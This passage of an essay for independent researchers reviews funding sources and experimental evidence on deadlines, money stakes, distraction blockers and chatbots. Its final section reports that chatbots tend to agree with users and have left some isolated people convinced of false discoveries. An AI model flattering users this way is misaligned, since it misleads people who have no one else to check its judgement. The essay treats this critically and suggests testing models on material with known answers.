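Parikh gave his reasons for closing the Long-Term Future Fund in its *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*. The managers thought their other work was more valuable, and many more funders had entered the field. Some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, were also legally complex for the charity behind the fund, so he had begun to limit what he considered. He didn't mention disappointment with people working alone. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund is also closing,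 according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

On the same day, EA Funds announced a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a new team and a different emphasis. The new fund says "What's scarce is organizations." It argues that fellowships and courses already develop plenty of people, but that there is much less help for people starting the organisations that could employ them. It expects a lot of money from AI fortunes soon and thinks the field has too few places to spend it. Gleave and Hobbhahn had wanted something similar years earlier.

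Individuals can still apply to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* at any time. Its page lists a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000, and the work it supports includes training for researchers. The fund is meant for early-stage work, so it suits someone starting a first project better than someone in the fifth year of the same agenda, who may have to look elsewhere.

One possible source of funding is Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka launched in the summer of 2026. Evaluators recommend projects, funders decide which evaluators to trust, and funders who like the same project split the cost. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August, and Habryka expected the round to give out $15 million to $25 million. Lightcone Commons reports in *The commons without the tragedy* that the grants have now been decided. Individuals in most countries remain eligible, and the platform's *Apply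 for funding* page asks only about the work, the use of the money, the people involved and some logistics.

The form is quick to fill in, but applicants may wait months for an answer. A researcher who applied the day after the August deadline could expect to hear around 23 January 2027, five months later. In 2021, Wentworth typically waited about a month. Funders on the platform can let chosen people make grants immediately, which may help some applicants, but they would be unwise to count on it.

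All these sources of money may also be exposed to a fall in the value of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked what would happen if the leading AI companies lost about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted had got an estimate of 10% from Claude for the chance of this, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that major donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who are both backing Lightcone Commons, have much of their wealth tied to AI. If he is right, a researcher who applies to several funds may still depend on the same few fortunes.

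## Experiments on deadlines, money stakes, blockers and chatbots

Experiments that randomly assign people to use a tactic or go without it can isolate the tactic's effect, unlike personal stories and grantmakers' impressions. Psychologists and economists have run such experiments on deadlines, money stakes and blockers, mostly with students and smokers.

All three are commitment devices. Economists usually explain why people need them by present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens today. Suppose a morning of writing takes 10 points of effort and brings 12 points of benefit a month later, and a researcher multiplies everything in the future by 0.7. A week ahead, the morning looks worthwhile, because the benefit counts as 8.4 and the effort as 7. On the day, the effort counts as the full 10 and the benefit still as 8.4, a shortfall of 1.6, so the researcher does something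 else. Now suppose that skipping the morning also means losing a stake worth 3 points the next day. That loss counts as 2.1, which is more than the shortfall, so the researcher writes. A stake of 2 points would count as only 1.4, too little to change the decision.

Hyndman and Bisin (2025) point out in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* that a deadline removes the option of doing the work later, when it might be easier. So even in theory a deadline can do harm, particularly to people who misjudge their own self-control.

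### Deadlines

*Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2002) is the famous evidence for deadlines. The first study was of 99 professionals taking a course at MIT, who had to write three short papers and lost 1% of the grade for each day a paper was late. One section of the course had evenly spaced deadlines, while students in the other chose their own. Committing to an early date brought no reward, yet only 27% of the students who chose their deadlines set all three for the last day. Grades averaged 88.8 with the fixed dates and 85.7 with the chosen ones. The gap shrank by more than half when the comparison included only those students who had spaced their chosen dates about evenly, so the timing seemed to matter more than who had set it. But there were only two sections, and any other difference between them could have affected the grades.

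Their second study was a better test. They hired 60 students to proofread three meaningless texts with 100 planted errors in each, paid them 10 cents per error found, and charged them $1 per day of delay. According to an earlier working paper (Ariely and Wertenbroch, 2001), students with weekly deadlines found 136 errors on average, those who set their own dates found 104, and those with only a final deadline after three weeks found 70.

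These differences are very large for a change of dates, and Hyndman and Bisin (2026) could not reproduce them. For their replication, published in *Psychological Science* like the original, they recruited 124 people at an American university in early 2025 and doubled both the pay and the fines. The three deadline groups did not differ detectably in errors found, days late or earnings. A nearly identical run with 120 people in 2024 had similar results.

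Hyndman and Bisin had to reconstruct the procedure because neither original author could supply the instructions, and they moved the task online. More than half of their participants failed to hand in all three texts, whereas the original article mentions no dropouts. Such noisy data could have hidden a modest benefit, but one as large as the original should have shown up. The original figures are also puzzling. The average student with only a final deadline was 12 days late in total, and at the stated rates would have owed about $5. When Hyndman and Bisin asked about the payments in 2014, Ariely recalled no such problem.

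Other experiments give little reason to expect more from extra deadlines. In one by Burger, Charness and Lynham, which Hyndman and Bisin describe, people could earn $95 by logging 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% of those with only a final deadline did so, compared with about 40% of those who also had weekly targets. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, found that students wanted to set themselves deadlines but were no more likely to finish with them. They attributed this to people waiting until the deadline was close and then finding the task harder than expected.

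Still, everyone in the proofreading and study-hours experiments had a final deadline, and the experimenters tested whether adding intermediate ones would help. Long's problem was that he could have gone on for years, so the failed replication is only weak evidence against the delivery date Rodriguez recommended. Hyndman and Bisin also concluded that intermediate deadlines make people finish earlier, though no better. Finishing earlier doesn't help a proofreader, but it is most of what Long needed if Rodriguez was right that his standards were too high.

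The MIT course also left out the main benefit of sharing work early, which is feedback. The instructor gave none until the end so that nobody would submit early to get comments.

Bisin and Hyndman's explanation does apply to research, where the time a task will take is much harder to predict than in proofreading. That is a reason to set a deadline for showing someone the work so far rather than for finishing it.

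### Money at stake

The best trials of money stakes are about giving up smoking. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines that approached 2,000 smokers in the street. The bank offered 781 of them a savings account with no interest and no withdrawals for six months. Customers who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and the bank gave the other customers' money to charity. Only 83 people, about 11%, signed up. They put in about $11 on average, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and 66% of them failed.

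The offer still seems to have helped. The bank gave surprise tests at 12 months, when smokers no longer had money at stake. Giné and colleagues estimated that smokers offered the account were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the comparison group, where 9% to 15% passed, depending on how one counts people who weren't tested.

It is less clear that the stake did this. If everyone untested counts as a smoker, 11.5% of those offered the account in the largest wave of recruits passed at 12 months, as did 8.5% of the comparison group. Fewer than a tenth of those offered the account had signed, and 18% of the signers passed. So even if none of the signers would have quit without the account, they explain less than 2 of the 3 percentage points between the groups. The rest must come from people who turned the account down, either by chance or, as Giné and colleagues suggest, because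 hearing about the offer made quitting seem more feasible. Karlan was president of stickK.com, which offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.

*Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation* (Halpern, French and colleagues, 2015) compared stakes with plain rewards among 2,538 employees of the American company CVS Caremark and their friends and relatives. Some could earn about $800 by quitting. Others had to deposit $150 of their own money, and would get it back plus $650 if they quit. Of those offered the reward, 90% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those asked for a deposit. After six months 15.7% of the reward groups had stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2% of the deposit groups and 6% of people who got only the usual help.

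Halpern and colleagues estimated, however, that the deposit did better by 13 percentage points (95% interval: 3 to 23) among the minority who would have accepted either offer. A stake may work well for the few people who, like Rodriguez, are willing to make one. The hundreds of dollars she thinks she paid Long don't prove that her stakes failed, since she could have lost several and still written more than she would have without them.

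People may agree more readily to stake money they don't have yet. In *Evaluation of Combined Financial Incentives and Deposit Contract Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Anderson, Horn and colleagues (2021) asked some smokers in Connecticut to commit future rewards for quitting to a deposit, and 26 of 59 agreed. In another group, six people heard about the deposit only after they had quit and earned the reward, and none took it up. Six people is a very small sample. The trial also enrolled 311 people instead of the planned 1,500, so its estimates of how many people quit are too imprecise to be very useful.

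A urine test can also show whether somebody has smoked recently, whereas people can disagree about whether a paper is finished. A researcher with $200 at stake could keep the money by sending in something useless. This is less of a problem if the researcher only promises to show a friend the current draft by Friday, and if the friend would notice a fake.

Neither of these trials tested an accountability partner, but they give some hints about involving another person. The Philippine bank offered most customers weekly visits from a deposit collector, and 12% of them signed, compared with 4% of those who would have had to go to a branch. Giné and colleagues thought the visits might add social pressure, but the visits also saved people a trip. Halpern and colleagues put some smokers in groups of six whose payments depended on one another's success, and these smokers did no better than those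 with individual incentives. Being grouped with people who have similar quitting dates is very different from having a daily call with a close friend.

### Blocking distractions

*Can Behavioral Tools Improve Online Student Outcomes?* (Patterson, 2015) reports the trial closest to Long's use of a blocker. It involved 657 students on a nine-week online statistics course from Stanford. All of them installed software that recorded how they spent time on their computers, and Patterson randomly gave three groups an extra tool.

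One group could set a daily limit on distracting websites. The software initially set the limit to the goal they had given in a survey, and emailed them every morning with the option to change it. Once they passed the limit, they had to unblock sites one at a time and give a reason for each. A second group got a reminder after every half hour of distraction. When students in a third group opened the course website, they could block distractions for up to an hour.

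Students with the daily limit spent 5.5 more hours on the course than those with no extra tool, an increase of 24%. Their grades were 0.29 standard deviations higher, about the gap in grades between students with doctorates and those with bachelor's degrees. They were also 11 percentage points more likely to complete the course, though the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 20 points. Patterson did not detect a benefit from the reminders or the on-the-spot blocker, but could not rule one out. Patterson (2018) reported the same main results when he published the work in an economics journal.

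The on-the-spot blocker may have done little because students hardly used it, accepting about two of the nine sessions they were offered on average. The offers came after they had opened the course website, when they had already got past much of the temptation without help. The daily limit applied whether or not they felt like working, and on average they changed it only once. This suggests it would help to set a program such as Long's Cold Turkey the evening before. But students with the daily limit also got an email every morning, which may explain part of the benefit.

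The course also gave these students their next task and a weekly homework deadline, so the trial has no bearing on Long's trouble choosing which project to finish. The gains were largest in the first weeks and among students whose backgrounds predicted they would do well. Only 18% of eligible students joined the study.

Long also put his phone away. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter measure with 467 people, who agreed to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. Half began at once, and the others waited two weeks and served as the comparison group. Average phone use in the first group fell from 314 minutes a day to 161.

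Performance on a computer test of sustained attention improved by 0.23 standard deviations, which Castelo and colleagues compare to reversing ten years of age-related decline. Well-being and mental health improved more, by 0.45 and 0.56, but those measures were self-reported, and everyone knew whether their phone was blocked. Participants also said they spent more time outdoors, with other people and exercising, which may help a lonely researcher in ways unrelated to work. The trial did not measure how much work anyone got done.

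Of the 467 participants, only 266 set up the app, and 119, about a quarter, kept the block on for at least ten of the 14 days. Putting the phone in another room for a morning is much easier to keep up, but it can't be expected to bring the same benefits.

### Chatbots as listeners and critics

Long hoped chatbots could stand in for some of the people a researcher talks to. He found ChatGPT's replies encouraging but bland. That doesn't matter much if the benefit comes from having to put the problem into words, since Rodriguez's "rubber duckie" doesn't need to reply.

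Current models can do far more than the ChatGPT of early 2023. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Even the tests Hyndman and Bisin ran for their replication are now out of date. They worried that participants would use a tool like ChatGPT for the proofreading, so they tried it themselves and judged the results poor to adequate. A researcher working alone today can have a model search the literature, look for mistakes in a proof or write the code for an analysis. Much of this is easy to check by running the code or opening the cited paper.

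It is much harder to verify a model's opinion that an idea is important. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, and long conversations with one have left some isolated people convinced that they had made a discovery. A more capable model doesn't necessarily fix this, because it can also make a better case for a bad idea. The risk is greatest for people with no colleagues to contradict the chatbot.

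Asking for harsh criticism only partly helps, because a model that finds fault whenever asked is as uninformative as one that always praises. The proofreading experiments suggest that it is better to test the model on material where the answer is already known. A researcher could plant a serious error in a copy of the draft and see whether the model finds it. To test its judgement of quality, they could mix their own proposal with a few that experts have rated, hide the names, and ask for a ranking in a fresh conversation. If the model can't tell the strong proposals from the weak ones, its opinion of the researcher's own proposal is not very informative.
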